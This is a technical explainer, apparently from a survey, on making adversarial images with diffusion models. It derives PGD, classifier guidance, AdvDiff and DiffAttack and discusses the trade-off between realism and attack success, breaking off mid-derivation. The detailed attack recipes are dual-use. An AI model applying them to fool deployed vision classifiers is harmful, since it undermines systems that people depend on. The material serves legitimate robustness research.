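# Adversarial images made with diffusion models, and the trade-off between realism and attack success

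## Adversarial images and diffusion models: the background

An adversarial image is one that a vision model gets wrong although people still recognise what it shows. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that gives a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list. It can also be a detector, which draws boxes around objects. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective colleagues showed in 2013 that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make a trained model misclassify it. For most of the following decade, researchers usually made adversarial images by adjusting a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice.

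Diffusion models, the image generators behind much text-to-image software, gave attackers another way to make adversarial images. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through many small steps, and an attacker can push each step towards a picture that the victim model (the model under attack) will mislabel. The attack success rate, the share of attempted images that the victim model gets wrong, is easy to raise if the picture's appearance doesn't matter. But the same push tends to damage the picture, so *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack effectiveness as conflicting aims.

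### Changing pixels within a limit

A norm-bounded attack may change each pixel, or all pixels together, by no more than a fixed amount. The attacker has a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$, and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible while $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The loss is a number that grows as the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives less probability to the correct label. The subscript $p$ fixes the ruler: $L_0$ counts altered pixels, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The standard solver is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the $L_\infty$ case as one repeated update:

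$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ clips the result so that no value differs from the original photograph by more than $\varepsilon$. A common limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale of 255. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been the standard attack for comparison ever since.

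The limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the change unnoticeable and the original label correct, so that the attacker doesn't need to ask anyone what the altered image shows. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

An altered image can look the same to people even if its pixel values are far from the original's. Slightly rotating or shifting a small picture of a horse changes nearly every pixel value, but people still see the same horse. In each of two examples from Sharif and colleagues, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both pictures fooled a classifier, but an attack with a tight limit on pixel changes would not find them.

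The researchers tested the other half of the claim in an experiment with 399 participants. A member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor to mislead both people and the network, changing as few pixels as possible (4.48% on average). Participants named these digits correctly 3% of the time, compared with 95% for the untouched digits and 97% for digits from a standard automatic attack that had changed slightly more pixels. A second test used small colour pictures, all at exactly the same $L_2$ distance from their originals, so distance could not explain any difference in accuracy. Participants were right 89% of the time when the researchers chose the changes to keep the picture's structure, and 57% of the time when they chose them to destroy it.

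These pictures were built to mislead people, and Sharif and colleagues note that published attacks may still be invisible at the same distances. A lower limit might also exclude such pictures. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) hold in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that staying within a small norm is sufficient to deceive the eye, though not necessary. The two papers can both be right if "small" means smaller than the thresholds in common use, but a limit that tight also makes an attack less likely to succeed.

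### Realism, closeness and label preservation

The participants in that experiment named what each picture showed and rated their confidence. They were not asked whether the picture looked doctored or matched an original. An image can be recognizable, look unaltered or match an original without having the other two properties.

Realism is how much an image looks like an ordinary, unaltered one when there is no original to compare it with. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who makes a new stop sign, perhaps smaller and in another typeface, which can pass for an ordinary sign without copying any existing one. Closeness is how little an image differs from the photograph it came from. A street scene may still be perfectly realistic after a parked car is changed from blue to green, but anyone with the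 original would spot the difference. Label preservation is whether people still assign the image to its intended class. A handwritten 3 under heavy grey speckle has obviously been altered but is still clearly a 3, whereas the digits edited by hand lost their label even though they stayed close to their originals by pixel count.

An unrestricted attack drops the pixel limit and must keep the image plausible in some other way. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, define the resulting kinds of adversarial image as sets. Let $f$ be the classifier and $O$ an oracle that returns the label a perfect human judge would give. Let $\mathcal{I}_U$ be all the images the classifier accepts, and $\mathcal{I}_N$ the natural images among them. Then the unrestricted, norm-bounded and natural adversarial images are

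$$\mathcal{A}_U = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_U : f(x) \ne O(x)\}$$

$$\mathcal{A}_C = \{x+\delta \in \mathcal{I}_U : x \in \mathcal{I}_N,\ \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta) \ne O(x+\delta)\}$$

$$\mathcal{A}_N = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_N : f(x) \ne O(x)\}$$

The sets are nested, $\mathcal{A}_N \subseteq \mathcal{A}_C \subseteq \mathcal{A}_U$. The first inclusion holds because a natural adversarial image is an unmodified image that the classifier gets wrong, which makes it a norm-bounded one with $\delta = 0$. For example, a classifier that relies on open water as a cue for "shark" may misclassify a photograph of a shark lying on sand, and other classifiers that learned the same cue from similar data may well misclassify it too.

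Two features of these definitions cause confusion later. First, "unrestricted" includes the norm-bounded images, so an attack with complete freedom may still produce only a tiny pixel perturbation. Collins and colleagues report that this happens when a victim's gradient steers a diffusion model in the most direct way. Second, $\mathcal{A}_U$ does not require realism. Song and colleagues, who introduced the unrestricted kind, limited their set to images that look realistic to people, but their definition leaves open how to check this.

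### What the attacker has to work with

PGD needs the gradient of the loss, which an attacker can compute only with a copy of the model. In the "white-box" case, the attacker has the victim model's own gradients and can use them to adjust the picture until the victim gives the wrong answer.

An attacker without a copy of the victim model can make images using a surrogate model whose gradients are available, then rely on transfer, which is success against a model that had no part in making the image. Transfer attacks usually succeed much less often than attacks on the surrogate itself. Song and colleagues made images of digits that one well-defended network always misclassified, kept those that people still read correctly, and tested them on five other classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 77% to 95%. Adding a little optimised noise to the images lowered that range to between 63% and 85%.

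Some attackers can only submit images to the victim model and read back its labels or probabilities, so they must find out by trial which changes help. The effort is measured in queries, which a service can count and cap. Papers often group these attacks with surrogate attacks as "black-box", which is a mistake because surrogate attacks need no queries.

These situations differ so much that a success rate means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had. The hardened network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour images kept 46% accuracy against their strongest gradient attack and more than 64% against attackers without its gradients. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) records the attacker's knowledge and query budget separately from diffusion's role in the attack. In image attacks, the diffusion model is normally the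 attacker's own copy of a public one, and only access to the victim model varies.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard version. Take a clean picture $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

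The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0. On their schedule of 1,000 steps, the picture's weight in the final mixture is about 0.006, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise. To train a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, they repeatedly draw a picture, a step $t$ and some noise at random, form $x_t$, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its noise prediction.

Since the mixing formula ties together the clean picture, the noise and the mixture, a prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean picture:

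$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This estimate is available at every step. Early on it is a blur, roughly an average of all the pictures that could lie under so much noise, and it sharpens as the noise falls. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) spells out, it forms $\hat x_0$ and then draws a slightly less noisy $x_{t-1}$ that fits both the estimate and the current $x_t$. (Purification, a defence, uses the same machinery: it adds noise to an incoming image and denoises it before classification.)

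An off-the-shelf classifier is trained only on clean photographs and performs badly on a half-noised $x_t$, so an attacker can't rely on its gradient there. Collins and colleagues, like several groups before them, therefore give the classifier the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ instead.

### Guidance

Left to itself, the sampler produces any picture that resembles its training data. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to request a particular class. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the next picture given a class $y$ is proportional to the model's own distribution for that step multiplied by the classifier's probability $p(y \mid x)$. The model's distribution is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the logarithm of the classifier's probability is close to a straight line over the small region that one step covers,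 the product is again a Gaussian with the same spread, and only its mean moves:

$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}$$

The derivation gives a guidance scale of $s = 1$. Using any other value amounts to replacing the classifier's probability $p(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)^s$, and a large $s$ concentrates the samples where the classifier is most confident.

At $s = 1$, with a diffusion model that had no class information of its own, the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like members of that class. They were unintentionally partway to being adversarial images. At $s = 10$, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the sampler produced convincing corgis, but with less variety. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explicitly states that classifier guidance can be read as an attempt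 to confuse a classifier by following its gradient.

An attack replaces the helpful classifier with the victim model and $y$ with a wrong label $y_a$, so $s$ sets how hard each step pushes towards the wrong label. Whether this produces the misclassified picture an attacker wants or a picture that really shows $y_a$ depends largely on how the classifier was trained. Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on noisy pictures and could raise $s$ tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. Collins and colleagues point out that training on noisy pictures itself hardens a classifier against attack. They note that with an ordinary classifier, the sampler typically produces a coherent picture that does not show the requested class but that the classifier assigns to that class anyway.

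The attacker also needs something to hold the picture to its true class. That is usually classifier-free guidance, in which one network learns to predict the noise both with a class label and without one. Sampling then uses an exaggerated version of the difference that the label makes:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

With $w = 0$ this is plain class-conditional sampling, and a larger $w$ makes the picture more typical of $y$. (Some papers write $1+w$ as a single weight.) The formula contains no classifier, so the two mechanisms can run in the same step. Classifier-free guidance moves the picture towards what people should see, and the victim's gradient moves it towards the label the attacker wants.

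### Latents and inversion

Running the diffusion process on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space, a design that the public model Stable Diffusion made popular. An encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. Noising and denoising take place on $z$, and a decoder then turns the finished latent back into pixels in one pass. At a compression factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square. A written prompt steers the denoising through cross-attention layers, in which each part of the picture draws on the words most relevant to it.

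Because of compression, the attacker changes the latent rather than individual pixels. The victim model takes pixels as input, so its gradient has to pass back through the decoder to reach the latent. A small shift in one latent cell alters a whole block of pixels in a way that depends on the decoder. The decoder tends to render such a shift as a plausible change of texture or shape, which favours realism, but limiting the change to the latent does not set any simple limit on the change to the pixels.

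Sampling from noise yields a new picture, for which closeness has no meaning. To alter a given photograph, the attacker first needs a latent that reproduces it, and finding one is called inversion. The usual method rests on DDIM, the denoising diffusion implicit model, a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way. Dhariwal and Nichol give its step, which in terms of the clean-image estimate is

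$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

With no randomness left in the denoising steps, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, and one can run the steps in reverse, from the photograph to the noise. Recovering $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$ requires the noise prediction at $x_t$, which is not yet known, so inversion uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ and assumes that neighbouring steps differ little. The small errors add up, and the reconstruction can differ from the photograph even before the attack begins. After inversion, the attacker changes the resulting latent and denoises it again. In latent diffusion, the same procedure runs on the compressed picture $z$ instead of on pixels, and "latent" can then refer to $z$ at any level of noise.

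### From adversarial networks to diffusion

Unrestricted attacks are older than diffusion models. Song and colleagues built theirs in 2018 on a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns a random vector, called a latent, into a picture in a single pass. It is trained against a second network that separates generated pictures from real ones. Song and colleagues used a generator that also took a class label, and searched for a latent that made the victim model misclassify the picture. The search penalised latents far from a random starting point and pictures that the GAN's own classifier no longer assigned to the intended class.

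The search does not guarantee that an image keeps its intended label, so Song and colleagues paid people to check, taking a majority vote of five for each image. They tested the attack on two classifiers with mathematical guarantees for small perturbations. People accepted 86.6% and 88.8% of the misclassified digits as the digit intended, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for the digit 1. Song and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they measure only label preservation, because every image counted had already fooled the classifier. The attack did not break the guarantees, which cover only perturbations below a stated size. People could often spot the synthetic digits, though less often than those made with PGD. They picked the synthetic digit from a pair 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For PGD, with its pixel limit raised until it fooled the same classifier about as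 often, the figure was 92.9%.

Later work with GANs tried to fix weaknesses in Song's attack. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that a classifier could quickly learn to resist the attack because the generator stayed fixed. The paper instead trained the generator against the victim classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues objected that a small move in Song's latent space could change the picture drastically. They used StyleGAN, which has separate controls for fine detail and broader style. Adjusting the detail made changes that people could barely see, while adjusting the style could alter a pose or make an object vanish.

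The pictures remained poor on large, varied collections of photographs. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) explain in *AdvDiff* that a generator learns from latents drawn at random from a Gaussian, never from latents shifted along a classifier's gradient. The latent also has few dimensions compared with the picture, so one strong shift may distort the image or turn it into a true picture of the wrong class. The success rate does not reveal this, because a picture that has really become the target class still counts as a success. They argue that a diffusion model spreads the shift over many steps and applies it to a representation with far more dimensions, with further denoising after each step except the last.

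The first diffusion attacks of this kind appeared in 2023. DiffAttack altered existing photographs by changing their latents, and AdvDiffuser added PGD-style changes during sampling. Dai and colleagues argued that such changes disturb the denoising process and lower image quality, so in AdvDiff they derived the adversarial changes from the guidance rule instead. By 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed had catalogued eighteen papers that use diffusion against image classifiers.

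## Steering the sampling of a new image with a classifier's gradient

AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, uses the victim model's gradient to steer a diffusion model as it generates a new image from noise. The diffusion model can already generate images of a requested class, and AdvDiff changes only how it samples. It shifts the unfinished image slightly after each denoising step and alters the noise from which sampling starts. Both changes need the victim's gradient, so this is a white-box attack unless the attacker uses a surrogate model.

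### One step of AdvDiff

Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a mushroom, $y$, to which the victim gives some other label, $y_a$. Each step begins exactly as it would without an attack. The sampler predicts the noise using the classifier-free guidance of Ho and Salimans, with "mushroom" as the class, works out the mean $\mu(x_t, y)$ of the next, slightly cleaner picture, and adds a little fresh noise:

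$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, y) + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size at that step. The attacker then feeds $x_{t-1}$ to the victim, computes the gradient $h$ of the log-probability of the wrong label, and moves the picture along it:

$$x_{t-1} \;\leftarrow\; x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,h, \qquad h = \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is the victim classifier's probability and $s$ is the guidance scale. The next denoising step takes the shifted image as input instead of the unshifted one.

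The factor $\sigma_t^2$ comes from Bayes' rule. The attacker wants to draw the next picture given both the current one and the wrong label:

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y_a) = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})}{p(y_a \mid x_t)}$$

The denominator does not contain $x_{t-1}$ and only rescales the result. The first factor in the numerator is the ordinary denoising step, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. For the second factor, Dai and colleagues assume that close to $\mu$ the classifier's log-probability is nearly a straight line with slope $g = \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu)$. Raising that factor to the power $s$, adding the logarithms and completing the square gives, with $x$ standing for $x_{t-1}$ and $\sigma$ for $\sigma_t$,

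$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + s\,(x-\mu)\cdot g \;=\; -\frac{\|x-\mu-\sigma^2 s g\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 s^2\|g\|^2}{2}$$

The last term is a constant, so the result is a Gaussian of the same width with its mean shifted by $\sigma^2 s g$. Dhariwal and Nichol used the same algebra to generate images of a chosen class with a classifier's help. The proof takes the gradient at $\mu$, but the algorithm takes it at $x_{t-1}$, after the noise is added. Dai and colleagues justify this difference on the grounds that the two points are close together.

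They present this derivation as the theoretical support that earlier attacks lacked, but it does not ensure that a person would still see a mushroom. It shows only that the sampler favours pictures that are likely for $y$ under the diffusion model and that the victim classifier assigns to $y_a$. The derivation also assumes that the two labels are independent given the noisy picture, as Collins and colleagues state explicitly. They add that once a guidance weight amplifies the class's influence, the guided distributions at successive noise levels no longer belong to any single diffusion process. Guided samples often look better anyway, but the derivation does not explain why.

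For the large photographic dataset ImageNet, AdvDiff runs on a latent diffusion model with the DDIM sampler. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so $\sigma_t = 0$ and the shift above would vanish. The way round this, also from Dhariwal and Nichol, uses the fact that a noise prediction is a rescaled gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures, $\nabla \log p(x_t) = -\epsilon_\theta(x_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Adding the victim's gradient to this one and converting back gives a corrected noise prediction:

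$$\hat\epsilon_t = \tilde\epsilon_t - h\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon_t$ is the prediction from classifier-free guidance and $h$ is the victim's gradient at $x_t$. The ordinary DDIM step then uses $\hat\epsilon_t$, so the gradient's coefficient varies from step to step. Dai and colleagues allow their own guidance scale to replace this coefficient.

### What a stronger push costs

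A picture consisting of a single number can show the trade-off within one step. The numbers here are illustrative. Let the denoising step have mean 0.50 and variance 0.04, and let the victim's probability for the wrong label be $\mathrm{sigmoid}(6(x-1))$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability rises from near 0 to near 1 around $x = 1$. At the mean, it is 0.047, and the slope of its logarithm is $g = 6 \times (1 - 0.047) \approx 5.72$. Ignoring the random noise, guidance with scale $s$ shifts the picture from the mean by $0.04 \times 5.72 \times s \approx 0.229\,s$.

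| Guidance scale $s$ | Position after the shift | Probability of the wrong label | Density under the denoising step, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.090 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

At $s = 0.5$ the wrong label's probability nearly doubles, and the denoiser could still easily have produced the picture. At $s = 2$ the probability is nine times its starting value, but the density has fallen to 7% of its peak.

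The general relation follows from the size of the shift, $\sigma^2 s g$. To first order, the gain in log-probability is the slope times the shift, and the cost in log-density is the squared shift divided by $2\sigma^2$:

$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma^2 s g^2, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{\sigma^2 s^2 g^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{gain}} \approx \frac{s}{2}$$

The gain in log-probability grows in proportion to $s$ and the loss of log-density grows with $s^2$, so each unit of gain comes with a larger loss as $s$ increases. In the example, the loss per unit of gain is about a quarter of a unit at $s = 0.5$. At $s = 2$, the formula gives a loss of one unit, but the true figure is nearer 1.2 because the sigmoid's logarithm flattens as the probability rises. At $s = 1$, the value that Bayes' rule gives, a slight further increase in $s$ would lower the log-density by as much as it raises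 the log-probability.

By the same formulas, many weak pushes work better than one strong push. Four steps at $s = 0.5$, each with the variance and slope of the example, would gain about as much log-probability as one step at $s = 2$, with a quarter of the total realism penalty. This supports Dai and colleagues' argument that a diffusion model has an advantage over a GAN because it can spread the shift over many steps, but only if the denoiser leaves the earlier shifts in place. They suggest that the denoiser partly removes PGD-style changes as noise, so other attacks have to inject larger ones.

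### Why density is not what people see

The density in the table measures how readily the denoiser would have produced the shifted picture. It does not measure realism, as the arithmetic for a large picture shows. A colour picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 values. In an ordinary, unguided step, the random noise alone puts the sample about 98,000 units of log-density below the peak, and this figure varies by about 300 from one draw to the next. A drop of two or three units would be too small to notice against that variation.

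Density under the whole model is no better a guide to realism. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that seeks the pictures with the highest density under a diffusion model. On a dataset of small photographs, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels had a higher density than the sampler's output. The high-density pictures were blurred or looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their density, and more blur raised it further. Over 1,344 sharp and blurred pictures, the model's density estimate had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, measured by the size of the compressed file.

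So a high density largely indicates a lack of detail. Blur raises the density, although it is easy to see. Faint speckle that misleads a classifier should lower the density because it adds information, even if nobody can see it.

*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) explains why better modelling would not make probability a reliable measure of realism. If a coin lands heads very slightly more often than tails, the single most probable long sequence is all heads, yet anyone who saw a program print it would suspect a bug. Probability measures how likely the model is to produce a picture, whereas a judgement of realism concerns whether the picture plausibly came from the model. Density also depends on how one represents the data. Under an exponential distribution, values near zero have the highest density, but after the substitution $e^{-x}$ all values have the same density. A latent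 diffusion model measures density over latents, so its ranking of two pictures need not match a ranking by density over pixels.

Requiring a typical density instead of a high one doesn't help either. Theis points out that, for Gaussian noise, this requirement fixes only the overall size of the values. An optimiser could satisfy it by adjusting a picture's contrast.

The relation between the benefits and drawbacks of guidance is therefore useful for comparing guidance scales within a step, but realism and label preservation need separate evidence.

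### Feeding the result back into the starting noise

At the end of a sampling run the attacker has a finished, noise-free picture $x_0$, on which the victim's gradient is at its most reliable. AdvDiff adds that gradient to the noise from which the run began:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + \bar\sigma_T^2\, a\, \nabla_{x_0} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_0)$$

The scale $a$ has the same role as $s$ in the single step, and $\bar\sigma_T^2 = 1 - \bar\alpha_T$ is close to 1. The sampler then restarts from the altered noise. It repeats this for $N$ runs, and the attacker keeps an image if the victim labels it $y_a$.

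Dai and colleagues derive this update the same way as the first. They use Bayes' rule to write the distribution of the starting noise, given the wrong label, as the known Gaussian that links $x_T$ to $x_0$ multiplied by a ratio of classifier probabilities. They then approximate the logarithm of that ratio as linear and complete the square. In a single denoising step, this approximation has to hold only over a short distance. It is much weaker here because $x_T$ is practically pure noise and lies far from $x_0$. The method also adds the gradient at the finished picture directly to the noise, without passing it back through the sampling steps. A change that would help in the finished picture may not help in the starting noise, so the update is better regarded as a heuristic combined with repeated attempts.

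The feedback is secondary in practice, since Dai and colleagues found that the shifts during denoising already fool the victim most of the time. They advise a small $N$ because the feedback disturbs the noise distribution that the diffusion model expects. Their ImageNet settings are $N = 5$, $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$. Dai, Liang and Xiao report in *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff* that raising $s$ to 10 tends to give noisy textures and raising $a$ to 10 can give noisy pictures.

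The version of AdvDiff published in 2024 reports a white-box success rate of 99.8% with these settings on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Collins and colleagues later re-ran the guidance with Stable Diffusion and got 99.6% with a randomly chosen wrong label and 99.9% with one similar in meaning to the true class. Against ViT-H, a much larger classifier, they got 92.6% and 98.7%, respectively.

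The result is solid, but it hardly separates AdvDiff from older methods, because one GAN attack in Dai's comparison reached 99.3%. It also doesn't show that the pictures kept their labels. To test this, Dai and colleagues gave 20 people 50 handwritten digits from each of two attacks and asked them to pick out those that had turned into a different digit. The participants picked out 10.2% of AdvDiff's digits and 42.5% of those from the GAN attack of Song and colleagues.

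### Guidance on noisy pictures

For most of the sampling, AdvDiff passes the victim a picture covered in noise, which an off-the-shelf classifier has never seen in training. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small classifier to recognise whether a face photograph was labelled "female", one on clean photographs and the other on photographs with the diffusion model's noise added. The copy trained on clean photographs fell to random guessing less than a quarter of the way through a 400-step noise schedule. Sampling runs through the schedule in reverse, so such a classifier gives no useful guidance for more than three quarters of the steps.

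Its gradients were also unstable. Vaeth and colleagues added the same noise pattern to the same photograph at two neighbouring noise levels, then divided the change in the gradient by the change in the picture. This ratio was far higher for the classifier trained on clean photographs. Its gradients can therefore point in quite different directions from one step to the next, so that their effects don't accumulate. *GradCheck* (2024) had described the same instability. When Vaeth and colleagues guided a diffusion model with the raw gradient, the shifts threw the sampler so far off course that it produced no pictures.

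The simplest remedy is to start the guidance late in the sampling. Dai and colleagues observed that their guidance had little effect early on, when the victim model cannot classify the image. Their supplement gives a step range of (0, 0.2] for ImageNet, which would confine the guidance to roughly the last fifth of the schedule. By then the image's layout is largely settled, so the guidance can change mainly details.

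The other remedy is to classify the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$. Vaeth and colleagues found that this restored high accuracy on noisy photographs and made the gradient much steadier, though not as steady as the noise-trained classifier's. They closed most of the remaining gap with a moving average, in which each step uses 99% of the previous push and 1% of the new gradient. Classifying $\hat x_0$ also needs far more memory, because the gradient must pass back through the diffusion network as well as the classifier.

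With both measures in place, the ordinary classifier could guide the sampling. On a dataset of synthetic pictures of sports balls, with baseballs as the target, the share that the classifier labelled as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%. The distance between the pictures and real examples of the class, measured with a separate network's features, fell from 155 to 18.5. The separate network was needed because the classifier had also guided the sampling, so adversarial pictures could have raised the share of baseball labels just as much. The gradient of an ordinary classifier can thus produce a real change of content, at least with three simple classes on a white background.

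*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows precisely how classifying the estimate departs from Bayes' rule. Exact guidance would run the classifier on every clean picture that could be under the noise and average the results, but the shortcut averages the pictures first and runs the classifier once. The average of many possible pictures of birds is a blur, and the classifier's output on that blur may have little to do with its output on any of the individual pictures. The mismatch should shrink as the noise falls and fewer pictures remain possible, which is a reason to combine the two remedies, as Collins and colleagues do. They decode the estimated clean latent into pixels for the victim classifier and switch the guidance on only after the first 300 of 1,000 noise levels.

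### The objection about non-robust gradients

Collins and colleagues suspect that, even with a perfectly steady gradient, AdvDiff could end up producing the picture it would have produced without the classifier's gradient, plus a faint perturbation. The diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural-looking pictures, while the victim classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. Since tiny pixel changes are enough to flip an ordinary classifier's answer, such regions often lie imperceptibly close to natural pictures. The result would then be much like running PGD on a generated image, but would take far more computation.

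They present this as a hypothesis, but the pictures are consistent with it. Collins and colleagues generated images with and without the guidance and found only minimal differences. Dai and colleagues had made a similar comparison in their supplement, using a mushroom. The changes followed the mushroom's contour and were much harder to notice than those from two other diffusion attacks, and Dai and colleagues considered this a merit. The two groups agree about how the guidance affects the picture but disagree about whether an unrestricted attack should aim for that effect.

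Shen and colleagues supply a reason why training on noise makes such a difference. Suppose a classifier's loss never exceeds some number $C$ but may jump abruptly from one picture to the next. Averaging it over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma_t$ smooths out the jumps, and they prove that the slope of the averaged loss is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma_t}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

A classifier trained on noisy pictures approximates this average, so a tiny change cannot alter its output much while $\sigma_t$ is large. The sampler therefore has to change the picture substantially to lower the classifier's loss. An ordinary classifier has no such bound at any noise level. The bound loosens as $\sigma_t$ approaches zero, so tiny changes can alter the noise-trained classifier's output most at the end of sampling.

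They showed the difference by leaving out the diffusion model. Starting from a random background, they took 1,000 steps along each classifier's gradient towards "cock" and then "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier produced shapes that resembled the birds, and the ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. In another test, they used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". In one run, the guidance failed to produce an indigo bird but the classifier's loss still fell to a low level, which is the combination an attacker needs.

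Starting only once the victim classifier can recognize the image probably strengthens the effect, because the remaining shifts are mostly small. The shift in each AdvDiff step is proportional to $\sigma_t^2$, which shrinks as sampling proceeds. On the schedule that Vaeth and colleagues used, the variance of the added noise falls from 0.02 to 0.0001. If $\sigma_t^2$ is set to that variance, the same gradient shifts the image only 1/200 as far at the last step as at the first.

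Despite this objection, an ordinary classifier's gradient can contain more than invisible noise. When Shen and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's gradient over ten random edits of the picture, such as shifts, resizings and colour changes, the colour and shape of the target began to emerge. Averaging tends to cancel out pixel patterns that work only in one exact position, but it preserves features such as a bird's colour. Collins and colleagues use the same technique, but found that it alone did not produce the kind of natural error they wanted, so their NatADiff also has the diffusion model draw features of the wrong class.

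How much the objection matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A faint perturbation is ideal for making one ordinary-looking picture that a known classifier gets wrong, because it leaves the picture's realism and label almost unchanged. It is less useful against a model whose gradients the attacker does not have. In Dai's test, 14.9% of the AdvDiff pictures made with ResNet-50's gradient fooled another common classifier, Inception-v3. In the re-run by Collins and colleagues, 35.0% did so when the target labels were random.

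## Altering a photograph through its diffusion latent

An attacker who alters an existing photograph, instead of sampling a new picture as AdvDiff does, has to keep the result close to the original as well as realistic and true to its label. DiffAttack, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), inverts the photograph part of the way to noise, changes the resulting latent and denoises it. Several later attacks use the same steps and differ mainly in how they keep the picture close to the original and how they calculate the gradient.

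### The common recipe

An encoder compresses the photograph $x$ into a latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and DDIM inversion carries that latent $\tau$ steps towards noise, to $z_\tau$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, which has one adjustable number for each number in the latent and starts at or near zero. The remaining denoising steps, written $R_{\tau\to 0}$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turn the result back into a picture:

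$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{D}\big(R_{\tau\to 0}(z_\tau + \delta)\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$, this returns the original photograph, apart from compression and inversion errors. A surrogate classifier $f$ then scores the picture, and the attacker adjusts $\delta$ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

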